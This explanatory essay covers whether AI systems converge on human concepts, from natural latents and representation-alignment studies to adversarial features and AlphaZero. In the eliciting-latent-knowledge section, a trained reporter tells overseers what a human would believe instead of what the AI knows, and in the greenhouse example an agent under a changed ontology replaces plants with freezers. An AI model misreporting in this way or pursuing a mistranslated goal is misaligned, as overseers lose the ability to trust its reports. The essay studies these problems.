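Adragna objects that any dataset contains a huge number of natural latents. All dogs have something in common, but so do all three-legged grey dogs, and 20 dogs can form about a million groups. The theorem doesn't determine which of these latents an AI will learn. One possible answer is that some latents are natural over far more of the world than others, which gives a learner more reason to track them. That would favour "dog" over "three-legged grey dog", but the prediction would then depend on how much of the world the learner has to deal with.

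*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that minds share concepts mostly because the minds themselves are similar. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", and a system with unlimited memory may not need concepts at all. Concepts also depend on goals. In a grid of 36 black or white pixels, where an agent can flip one pixel at a time, an agent that earns points for making the top half black and the bottom half white will distinguish the two halves, while one that earns points for a white rim and a black centre will distinguish the rim from the centre.

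Wentworth accepts in reply that the systems must deal with much the same environment. He thinks that different senses matter less as capability grows, since people can't see infrared or radio waves but found both concepts useful once they could build detectors. He doesn't accept that the systems need similar goals or constraints. He thinks it would be strong evidence against his hypothesis if capable, general-purpose agents with different goals didn't converge on the same concepts. He argues that an environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions, and that narrower agents use some of them while fully general agents can use nearly all. Other concepts are possible but take more resources to use.

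The pixel game is consistent with the theory of natural latents but involves concepts that the theory leaves out. Each game starts from a random grid, so no part of it contains information about any other part, and the only natural latent is the empty one. The concepts of the halves, the rim and the centre come entirely from the scoring rule. The theorem doesn't guarantee that another agent will have these concepts, though anyone who learned the rule could understand them. Wentworth's reply therefore applies best to concepts that help with many goals, and an AI may also have concepts that reflect only its own goals.

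### Translations nobody can compute

The theorem doesn't limit how much computation the observers can do. When H(A|B) is zero, there is a rule for getting from Bob's latent to Alice's, but Alice may be unable to use it, just as an eavesdropper can't read an encrypted letter without the key. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate must still work out which words refer to which latents. Wentworth also warns that anyone trying to apply these results directly to large language models is probably deeply confused.

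Limits on computation can also prevent people from acquiring a concept that meets both conditions. Suppose a program prints two frames of static using two different secure generators, both started from the same 256-bit seed. Each frame has 900 dots, which is almost certainly enough to determine the seed, so redundancy holds. The seed fixes both frames, so once it is known, neither frame gives any further information about the other, and mediation holds as well. The seed is therefore a natural latent with almost no error, yet a person who studied the frames would find no connection between them.

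The theorem doesn't cover this person and an AI that knew the seed, because only the AI could predict the dots. The practical way for the person to get the concept is for the AI to give them the seed and the programs that use it.

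## Whether neural networks converge on human concepts as they scale

The theorem about natural latents gives conditions under which one observer's concept must be recoverable from another's, but it doesn't show that any real learner meets them. Researchers can look for evidence in neural networks, because they can read the numbers a network computes for any picture or sentence and compare them with another network's numbers or with people's judgements.

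Researchers need separate tests for whether networks come to resemble one another and whether they come to resemble people. For example, one network might match people closely because engineers trained it to, while other networks might not.

### Comparing representations

A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation of that input. Researchers compare two networks by looking at which items each one represents as similar. Comparing the lists number by number wouldn't work, because the lists may differ in length and numbers in the same position may be unrelated. Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems represent the same items as similar.

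One common measure counts shared nearest neighbours. For each item i, it takes the k items closest to i in network A, written N_A(i), and the k closest in network B:

score = average over items i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

To compare a vision network with a language network, researchers give the vision network a set of pictures and the language network their captions. They then check how many of the pictures that the first network places nearest to a given picture match the captions that the second places nearest to its caption. If two of the ten nearest match for a picture of a lighthouse, the lighthouse scores 0.2. With k neighbours and n items, unrelated networks score k/(n − 1) on average, which is about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

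Kernel comparison builds a table, or kernel, for each network of how similar every item is to every other. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) then scores the match between two whole tables from 0 to 1. This score can be high even when the two networks' representations are unrelated. If each item is represented by a long list of random numbers, the lists are almost completely dissimilar to one another, so both tables have large numbers down the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, and they look alike. For n items and lists of d random numbers, CKA is roughly d/(n + d), which gives 0.8 for 1,024 items and lists of 4,096 numbers. The numbers in real networks are far from random, so the effect is smaller, but wider networks, which produce longer lists, still tend to score higher.

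Depth causes a similar problem. A vision network with 24 layers and a language network with 32 have 768 pairs of layers, and researchers usually report the score of the most similar pair. With more pairs, the highest score is likely to be higher by chance, so deeper networks can look more alike just because they have more layers to compare.

Researchers often compare networks with people using odd-one-out judgements, in which a person sees three objects and picks the one that doesn't belong. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) explains that the network's choice is the object left over when the two with the most similar representations are removed. Random guessing matches people a third of the time. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) uses a dataset of 4.7 million such judgements, which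 12,340 people made about 1,854 objects. These cover less than half a per cent of the roughly one billion possible triples. Many triples, such as a lion, a spanner and a cake, have no clear answer. People disagree about those, so even a perfect model of the average person would get many of them wrong.

Shared training data can raise the score on any of these measures. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that GPT, Llama, PaLM and other language models were all trained on parts of Common Crawl, a huge copy of the web. Two networks may score as similar because they were trained on the same pages.

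### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different training data, objectives and kinds of input are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of real things. Pictures and sentences are like the shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks increasingly represent the reality that produces them.

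Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models. Those that did well on many visual tasks had more similar representations than the weaker ones. They then compared language models with vision models on captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models. The highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. That is about 16 times the chance level, but they leave open whether the rest is noise or a real difference.

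They suggest three causes:

- **Many tasks.** Fewer representations work well for a thousand tasks than for ten, so networks with broad training have fewer options. Richens and colleagues' theorem about agents with many goals has a similar basis.
- **Capacity.** If one representation is best, a small network may be unable to express it, and different small networks will settle for different substitutes. Large networks are more likely to reach it.
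- **Simplicity.** Networks tend to find simple ways to fit their data, and Huh and colleagues think that larger ones do so more strongly. This would stop a large network from using its extra capacity on something complicated and peculiar to itself.

Huh and colleagues also prove convergence for an idealised world, in which cameras and writers both record every event one-to-one. They consider networks that learn to tell inputs that occur close together from inputs that don't. The best such network makes the similarity of two items a and b equal, up to a constant, to their pointwise mutual information:

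log₂ [P(a,b) / (P(a) P(b))].

Suppose lighthouses appear in 1 per cent of scenes, the sea in 10 per cent, and both in 0.8 per cent. Their pointwise mutual information is log₂ 8, or 3 bits, because they appear together eight times as often as they would by chance. If captions mention everything in view, a language network will learn the same 3 bits as a vision network. But writers leave out what readers take for granted. If only 0.2 per cent of captions mention both, and each word is as common as before, the figure drops to 1 bit. What people choose to mention therefore affects which things a language network represents as similar, even if it learns perfectly.

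Huh and colleagues accept that their proof requires records to correspond one-to-one with the events they record. They expect that networks given different kinds of input can agree only to the extent that those inputs share information, and they found that more detailed captions increased agreement. They don't expect systems built for one narrow task to converge.

### Larger collections and stricter measures

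In 2026 several groups tested the hypothesis again. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for the width and depth of the networks. They paired each picture with a random caption, repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers, and did this many times. The score that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled comparisons exceeded became the new zero:

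calibrated score = (observed − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

or zero if the observed score was below the threshold.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it, and they no longer saw a systematic increase in CKA with size. For shared neighbours, the correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are near each other but not on the distances between them.

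*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that this comparison changed two things at once. The shared-neighbour measure is local and ignores distances, while CKA covers the whole collection and depends on numerical similarities. The paper therefore added a measure that covers the whole collection but ignores distances. For each model, it finds the shortest set of links that joins all the items into one network, called a minimum spanning tree, then counts the links that two models' trees share. This measure also rose with model size after calibration. It is not fully independent of shared neighbours, however, because the tree always includes each item's link to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree.

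Their next experiment varied noise tolerance directly. When two models shared a link, You and colleagues gave it a weight of

exp(−|log(distance in A / distance in B)| / τ),

after putting each model's distances on a common scale. A small τ means that even a slight mismatch counts heavily.

| τ | Weight of a link with a 10% mismatch | Neighbour agreement left | Tree agreement left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
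| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | under 0.001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Stricter weights can only lower the score, so the decline itself proves little. More importantly, the increase with model size also flattened. Larger networks are more alike in which things they group together, but there is much less evidence that they are converging on the same exact distances.

The number of items matters even more. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, ten neighbours are the nearest 1 per cent, and a picture of a car may have only a few other vehicles near it in either network. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*. The car's nearest neighbour in a vision network could then be a car in the same pose, while in a language network it was a caption about the same model of car. The score for ten neighbours fell from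 0.135 to 0.008, and for a single neighbour from 0.058 to 0.001.

Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language networks still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections, so a harder test doesn't fully explain the drop in agreement between vision and language networks. Their score of 0.008 is about 12,000 times the chance level, so the pictures and captions still had something in common. When Koepke and colleagues kept the neighbourhood at 1 per cent of the collection, agreement stayed stable, but among 15 million items that means comparing the nearest 150,000. They conclude that vision and language networks share broad categories but organise the details differently.

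On pictures from ImageNet, a large collection with category labels, longer captions improved agreement only until they reached 100 to 250 words, and a difference remained. The two kinds of network agreed best when the researchers kept only the three main directions in which the representations varied. The correlation between their similarity rankings was then 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as the researchers added finer directions back. Networks of the same kind agreed about those finer directions, so the directions weren't noise.

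Koepke and colleagues examined 55 language models and found that the recent ones departed from the old trend, as their alignment with vision levelled off while their scores rose on tests of science, general knowledge, mathematics and logic. The trend partly continued on two tests closer to ordinary text prediction.

In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) attribute some of this to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and alignment with vision was 0.46 using Wikipedia's short, noisy captions and 0.66 using careful human descriptions. The correlation was still 0.59 when those descriptions were cut to a tenth of their length, so clear captions seem to matter more than long ones. Alignment did not correlate significantly with mathematical ability, which has less to do with what things look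 like. But these comparisons again used ten neighbours among 1,024 items. They support a continuing trend in broad categories, which is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' finding that the details don't match.

Herbst and colleagues also report that, with Wikipedia captions, the best match between a vision and a language network was 0.143, while the best between two vision networks was 0.538. With better captions, the first figure rose above 0.3, which is higher than the score for CLIP, a system whose picture and text networks engineers trained together to match. So 0.3 is a substantial score, but networks with the same kind of input still agree much more.

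None of these scores shows that one network lacks information that another has. Huh and colleagues cite work in which a single linear transformation of a vision network's output let a language model answer questions about pictures. The output already contained the information, but in a form the language model couldn't use directly. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers also don't agree on what networks would be converging towards.

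### Agreement with people

If brains and networks are both approaching the same model of reality, whatever makes networks more similar to each other should also make them more similar to brains. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) tests the Platonic hypothesis by checking this prediction.

For vision, two results count against the prediction. Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues, in *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022), compared networks with people's odd-one-out choices and found that a network's size and architecture made almost no difference to the agreement, while its training data and objective mattered much more. Drew Linsley and colleagues reported in 2023 that as networks became better at classifying ImageNet pictures, they became worse at predicting the activity of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a part of the monkey brain involved in recognising objects.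 Among earlier, less accurate networks, the better classifiers had also been better at predicting this activity. People wrote the ImageNet labels, so the later networks were getting closer to human answers while relying on less brain-like representations.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also fitted a linear transformation to each network to best reproduce human choices, then tested it on held-out objects. Agreement with people improved substantially, so the networks already contained much of the information people used to judge which objects were alike, but weighted it differently.

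In later work the group used human judgements to change the networks. A transformation fitted only to human choices can damage fine distinctions that a network already makes, so a 2023 method preserved each item's relations to its neighbours while rearranging the broader categories. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, the group trained one model to imitate human judgements and used it to adjust others. The adjusted networks agreed better with people and performed better on several ordinary vision tasks. The gain on those tasks suggests that human groupings contain something useful that the networks had missed. These results aren't evidence that networks converge on human concepts without help, since the researchers supplied the judgements.

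Language models give more favourable results. Changde Du and colleagues (2025) asked a language model and a multimodal model, which accepts pictures as well as text, millions of odd-one-out questions about the same 1,854 objects. They extracted 66 dimensions of similarity from the answers. People could interpret many of these dimensions, and the objects formed clusters much like those in human judgements. *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition* (2025) reviews studies in which language models' internal states predicted brain activity in people listening to stories or looking at pictures. The middle layers gave the best predictions.

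*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) found that when several pictures could go with one caption, the ones people preferred aligned more closely with a language model's representation of the caption than the others did. How far artificial and biological networks correspond in general is still controversial, according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026).

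### Robins, penguins and compression

People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, and an orange as a more typical fruit than a squash. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) used ratings like these from 1970s psychology experiments to compare human categories with those of more than 40 language models. The data covered 1,049 items in 34 categories.

The models' representations of the items were grouped automatically and compared with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, a small model from 2018, scored 0.60 and did as well as or better than models a hundred times its size. The models did much worse on typicality. For most of them, the similarity between an item's representation and its category's correlated below 0.2 with people's ratings of how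 typical the item was.

The models might still have the missing information in another form. Shani and colleagues compared representations of words, and asking a model whether a robin or a penguin is the more typical bird would be a different test. They needed access to internal representations, so they couldn't test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

They then scored each set of groups C for the items X with a formula based on rate-distortion theory and the information bottleneck:

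L = I(X;C) + β × (average squared distance of items from the centre of their group).

The first term is the number of bits that knowing an item's group gives about which item it is. For 34 equal groups, this is log₂ 34, or about 5.1 bits. The second term is the distortion. With β set at 1, the groups derived from models scored lower than the human categories at every number of groups tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep apparently inefficient categories because these help with flexible reasoning.

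But the comparison favours the models. K-means, which formed their groups, minimises the squared distances within groups, and those distances are the second term of L. Human typicality ratings don't give items positions in space, so Shani and colleagues presumably measured the human categories with the models' distances. In that case, the human categories would almost certainly score worse, whatever people's concepts were like. The choice of β = 1 is also somewhat arbitrary, because L adds bits to squared distances. Doubling every number in a representation quadruples the second term without changing any item's neighbours.

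The result is more informative about people's interests than about their tolerance for error. If people used the same distortion measure as k-means but accepted more or less error, they would have fewer or more groups, and those groups would still be nearly the best possible for their number. Shani and colleagues found groups that scored better on this measure than people's did at every number they tried, so people must be grouping for something else. Someone furnishing a house has good reason to put lamps and rugs in one category, even if the two words occur in different kinds of sentence.

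In information bottleneck terms, this would be a difference in the relevance variable. Shani and colleagues used similarity within groups instead of an external relevance variable. Zaslavsky and colleagues used perceived colour as the relevance variable and found that human colour vocabularies were close to optimal. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) reports that language models approach optimal compression during training when the relevance variable is the text that comes next. People and language models may therefore both compress efficiently but for different purposes. Showing that human categories are inefficient would require scoring them on what people use them for.

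### The world, or what people wrote about it

A language model that groups robins with sparrows may have found a pattern in birds, or it may have learned the grouping from millions of sentences by people who had already noticed the pattern. The first explanation gives more reason to expect the same grouping from an AI that learned from other sources.

Shani and colleagues' results suggest that text explains much of the agreement between models and humans on categories. Word2Vec and GloVe, simple programs from the early 2010s that learn only from which words occur near each other, matched human categories about as well as many recent language models. In one model with seven billion parameters, most of the agreement had appeared by training step 100,000 of 557,000. Models don't seem to need great size or long training to recover categories that writers already express in text. Text may also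 explain the multimodal models' odd-one-out answers, since those models were trained on many descriptions of the objects.

Vision networks that learn without captions or labels are better evidence for the world's contribution. Koepke and colleagues got their score of 0.135 by pairing one such network, DINOv2, with a language model, so some broad categories must be recoverable from pictures alone. Captions still have an effect. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, aligned better with language models than other vision models did. Its alignment fell after further training on ImageNet's labels, so human input does not always increase alignment.

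Even unlabelled photographs reflect human choices. People photograph what interests them and usually put it near the middle of the frame. Cameras record red, green and blue because human eyes have three types of colour receptor. This complicates one of Huh and colleagues' examples. They worked out how similar colours are from how often they occur together in small photographs and in text, and both gave roughly the arrangement that people perceive. The agreement could reflect how colours are distributed in the world, but the cameras were designed for human vision and did not record the ultraviolet light that bees can see.

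A cleaner test would use recordings that nobody had selected or described, such as sound from microphones on the sea floor or video from cameras that switch on at random. Researchers could train several networks on separate recordings, with no human text, and check whether the networks formed the same categories and whether marine biologists, who know whales and ships by other means, recognised them. If the networks formed the same categories but the biologists did not recognise them, that would be evidence that networks converge with one another but not on human concepts.

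## Machine concepts that people lack

A network trained on sea-floor recordings might group sounds in a way that helps it predict the next sound, even though no biologist can hear what the sounds in a group have in common. By Dennett's criterion, the pattern would be real for the biologists too, but only the network could detect it and use it to predict sounds.

Animals provide milder examples of patterns that people miss. Many birds have a type of colour receptor that people lack, so plumage that looks dull to us may be striking to another bird. Scientists can measure the light to find out what they are missing, but with a neural network they often don't know what to measure.

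### Features that people can't see

In the 2010s researchers found adversarial examples, pictures with tiny changes that can make an image classifier confidently give the wrong answer. One network labelled a panda as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence after a change that nobody could see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that such changes alter features that really do predict the label. Many researchers had thought that adversarial examples came from accidents in the training data or from erratic behaviour on unusual inputs.

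Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let a feature f turn a picture x into a number. The feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if it stays useful when an adversary makes the worst change δ from some set of small changes:

average of [min over allowed δ of y × f(x + δ)] > 0.

A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, each on average 0.02 brighter than normal in one class and 0.02 darker in the other, with random variation that has a standard deviation of 1. A single pixel gives the right class 50.8 per cent of the time, and the sum of all the pixels gives it 97.7 per cent. If an adversary shifts every pixel by 0.04 towards the other class, the sum is right only 2.3 per cent of the time. An observer who ignores changes of 0.04 in a pixel will miss both the adversary's change and the pattern.

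To test whether real pictures contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues chose a new label for each picture in a collection, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog. They altered the pixels slightly until an ordinary network gave the picture its new label, then filed it under that label. To a person, the altered collection looked like ordinary pictures with wrong labels. The researchers trained new networks on this collection alone and tested them on unaltered pictures with the correct labels.

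| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10 per cent. The fixed rule is the harder test because it might label every dog "cat", and a network that relied on visible shapes would then get nearly every test picture wrong.

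Ilyas and colleagues also built training pictures that kept mainly the features used by a network that resists small changes to its input. Networks trained on these pictures in the ordinary way were much harder to fool, so the vulnerability comes partly from the data.

Critics soon narrowed the claim. Gabriel Goh found that traces of visible features in the randomly relabelled pictures could account for a small part of the accuracy. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that didn't fool other networks and couldn't be used to train a new network to classify well. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a rival explanation, in which a network stores more features than a layer has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another.

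Interference might explain why networks are so easy to fool, but predictive features are still needed to explain the relabelling experiment. A network can score 43.7 per cent on unaltered pictures only by using something those pictures contain. The experiment is therefore good evidence that there are useful features people don't notice. Researchers still disagree about how many adversarial examples depend on these features.

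People can partly recognize what networks respond to. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) cites a study by Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone in which people guessed, well above chance, which labels a network had given to nonsense images. In another study, altered pictures misled people who had only a short time to look.

### Real features or artefacts

A feature that predicts labels on new pictures isn't just noise, but Buckner argues that it may still be an artefact, something that the method of observation adds. A lens flare in a photograph helps to locate the light source, but nothing in the scene has the flare's shape. Buckner also describes a forest in Germany where flickering light gave him a migraine aura whenever he cycled through on a sunny day. He had none elsewhere in the country, so the aura was a perfect sign that he was in that forest,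 though it wasn't a feature of the forest.

Dennett's criterion applies to these cases once someone specifies the data. A lens flare is a real pattern in a photograph, because mentioning it shortens the description of the pixels, but it isn't a pattern in the arrangement of objects in front of the camera. Suppose people mostly photograph dogs outdoors and cats indoors, where cameras produce more electronic noise. The noise would predict whether a photograph is labeled "dog" or "cat" and would be a real pattern in the photographs, but a zoologist couldn't learn anything about dogs from it.

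Buckner adds that whether something counts as an artefact can depend on its purpose. The director J. J. Abrams deliberately filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flares to suggest a bright future, so an editor who removed them would remove part of the picture. But a viewer who took a flare for a weapon firing would still be wrong.

One way to identify an artefact is to find its cause. Image-generating networks used to leave faint checkerboard patterns in their pictures. Engineers traced these to the step size in one of the networks' operations and changed the method. Researchers could similarly look for the design choices that produce each kind of non-robust feature.

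Researchers can also check whether different methods find the same feature, which is Ladyman's triangulation applied to machine learning. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool networks with a different design, which suggests that the features aren't specific to one design. But if all the networks learned from the same photographs, a feature they share could come from the cameras rather than the dogs. To find out which, researchers would need pictures from other cameras or another kind of measurement.

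Buckner's third suggestion is to intervene. Medicine that stops the aura doesn't change the forest. Neural networks that analyse proteins use complicated patterns called interaction fingerprints, and Buckner assumes, for the sake of argument, that these resemble non-robust features. If chemists could alter a fingerprint to make a protein fold in a chosen way, that would be strong evidence that the fingerprint wasn't an artefact. He admits that this test would be too strict for some sciences, which can only check whether a pattern holds across many situations.

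Some inscrutable features may also be dispensable. Goh describes one type that mixes a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one. It resembles the string that Suñé and Martínez padded with random digits, since a simpler pattern is just as useful. Ilyas and colleagues say such mixtures can't explain their results, because networks trained on the mixtures wouldn't have done well on ordinary pictures. Goh's other type combines many weak, largely unrelated features into one useful feature, as in the example of the 10,000 pixels. Buckner thinks a mature science might keep features like that.

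### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess makes it easier to tell whether an unfamiliar concept is useful, because winning means the same thing for people and machines. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered from its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people don't have.

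Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a list of weights, one for each number in a layer of AlphaZero's network. A position's score for the concept is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by its weight. AlphaZero compares possible continuations when choosing a move, so they searched for weights that gave higher scores along the continuation it selected than along the ones it rejected, while keeping the total size of the weights as small as possible. They ran the search on positions where two versions of AlphaZero from late in training chose different moves, since concepts learned at that stage were less likely to be elementary.

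Most of the results were useless, too specific or already familiar, so they applied two filters:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20 per cent of a concept's positions. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.
- **Novelty.** They checked whether they could reconstruct a concept's weights more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from grandmasters' games. This removed a further 27.1 per cent of those that remained.

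Fewer than 2 per cent of the candidates remained after filtering. A comparison of 17,184 positions gave some independent evidence that AlphaZero's games contained something that human games lacked. In one layer of AlphaZero's network, positions from its own games varied in 8,269 independent directions, while positions from human games varied in 7,857. But this comparison and the novelty filter both rely on AlphaZero's network to represent human games, and neither can detect an idea that grandmasters know but rarely have a chance to play.

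Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each worked on puzzles based on three or four of these concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
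| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn near the king, and then moved it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened Black's king, which let White later give up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a bishop and a knight, worth six together. Without that weakness, the sacrifice would have lost the game.

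AlphaZero surprised the grandmaster by how it combined two familiar ideas, provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen. Schut and colleagues suggest that people bring stronger assumptions about which ideas suit a position, while AlphaZero gives less weight to the value of the pieces. Its goal was also different, because it learned to play the best move, whereas people may try to exploit an opponent's tiredness or shortage of time.

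The gains are encouraging, but the study was very small. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but this split of results implies a standard error of at least 0.3. That puts the gain less than three standard errors above zero, rather than about seven.

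The later puzzles may also have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues compared their student networks with others trained on random positions. In a similar comparison for people, some grandmasters would study AlphaZero's answers to unrelated puzzles.

The study supports the claim that people can learn some unfamiliar machine concepts. It can't show what share of such concepts people could learn, because the researchers selected concepts that were easy to teach to another network and the pupils were among the best players in the world.

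### New words and reportable states

The grandmasters learned from examples because nobody had words for what they were learning. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining new words for such concepts. They start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, and treat understanding AI as a problem of communication. A good new word would be general enough to use in many contexts but specific enough to convey precise information. The information bottleneck describes a similar trade-off for colour words.

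Researchers introduced one new word that controlled the length of a language model's answers and another that made its answers more varied. This showed that a new word can help people instruct a model, but both words convey ideas that people already had. Naming a concept that only the model has is harder, because somebody must first find it and then work out when it applies. Methods like the one used on AlphaZero could provide candidate concepts.

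Other researchers ask which of its internal states a model could put into words. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to a theory that a small part of the brain's activity is available for speech and deliberate reasoning while the rest runs automatically. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that the paper's tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how an internal state affects the model's eventual outputs, averaged over many contexts. This identifies the concepts the model is ready to express. Gurnee and colleagues argue that these concepts form a privileged set like the brain's workspace, and that most of the model's processing stays outside it.

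If they are right, a model's account of what it is doing will leave out much of what it computes, even if the account is honest. The lens also identifies states by their effect on what the model writes, so a concept with no word of its own would presumably appear as a mixture of words for neighbouring concepts, or not at all.

### Goals in a replaced ontology

Differences between concepts matter more when someone has used one to define a goal. An agent plans with a model of its environment, and its goal may refer to things in that model. De Blanc (2011) points out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that the goal may no longer be well defined if the agent adopts a better model with different things in it. He calls this an ontological crisis. The agent has to resolve the crisis before it can plan, and he argues that it needs a well-defined procedure to do so.

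Suppose a greenhouse controller earns one point a day for each plant that is alive and none for a dead one. It then adopts a model based on the condition of plant cells, which has four states. A simple procedure looks up how often the old model called a plant in each new state "alive", and uses that share as the state's value:

U_new(n) = Σ P(o|n) U_old(o), summed over the old states o,

where n is a new state.

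| New state | How often the old model said "alive" | New value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growing | 100% | 1 |
| Dormant | 80% | 0.8 |
| Decaying | 0% | 0 |
| Frozen shoot tip | No cases | Undefined |

If the controller can keep either nine growing plants or ten dormant ones, it will keep the growing ones, because it counts each dormant plant as 0.8 and so the ten as eight. But the old model may have mistaken one dormant plant in five for dead. If so, each dormant plant should count as 1, and the controller should keep the ten. It could look for such mistakes by checking what happens to the plants later. In the old model, living plants could grow and dead ones couldn't, so a dormant plant that grows again in spring should count as living.

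Matching states by their behaviour doesn't help with the frozen shoot tips, because nothing in the old model behaved like them. They neither grow nor decay while frozen, but they can grow into plants after thawing. The controller's whole plan now depends on how much it values a frozen tip, a question that never came up under the old model. If a freezer holds 1,000 tips for the cost of one growing plant, the controller will replace its plants with freezers as soon as it values a tip at more than a thousandth of a plant.

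### Getting a model to report what it knows

In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, posed a related problem it called eliciting latent knowledge. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera will show. A thief might steal the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The AI's internal state may contain the information that the diamond is gone, while the people watching the screen see nothing wrong.

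Those people could train a second program, a reporter, to read the AI's internal state and answer questions about the vault. They would reward it for correct answers in cases they could check. But two different reporters would do equally well. One translates the AI's information about the diamond into an answer. The other works out what a person watching the screen would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when that person would be mistaken, and in those cases the people who wrote the training answers would be mistaken too.

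More training examples of the same kind don't help, so the result depends on which reporter training tends to find. If the AI has a single variable for the diamond's location, the honest translation is short, so training may find it. If the AI represents the vault in terms that no person uses, the translation could be longer than a model of a person's beliefs, and training that favours simple solutions will favour the wrong reporter. The Jacobian lens doesn't solve this by itself, because a model could be disposed to output either that the diamond has gone or what the guards would believe.

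### When the mismatch matters

A mismatch between human and machine concepts is harmless if people can state what they want in terms that both sides apply in the same way, and if that statement covers everything they care about. AlphaZero's concepts don't change what counts as checkmate, however strange they are. The second condition is harder to meet outside a game, because a model that learned only what its reward required may have left out something its owners valued but forgot to mention.

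In other cases a translation exists but makes mistakes. The theorem about natural latents limits how much uncertainty can remain, provided its conditions hold. But an error rate that is low on ordinary cases may be too high for an agent that searches through many options. Suppose an AI considers 10,000 plans, of which 100 are good by human standards, and its version of "good" is right about 99 per cent of the good plans and 99 per cent of the bad ones. It will accept 99 good plans and 99 bad ones, so a plan picked at random from those it accepts is as likely to be bad as good. If it picks the plan with the highest score, it may do even worse, because some plans may score highly because the translation is wrong about them.

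Sometimes there may be no translation to find. The machine may have discarded the information, as a model trained only on ants may have done with information about berries. Or the information may be present, but nobody can extract it in a reasonable time, like the seed behind frame F. In the greenhouse, the difficulty is in the human concept. The people who set the goal had never decided whether a frozen shoot tip counts as a living plant, so the controller couldn't settle the question even with a perfect record of every cell.
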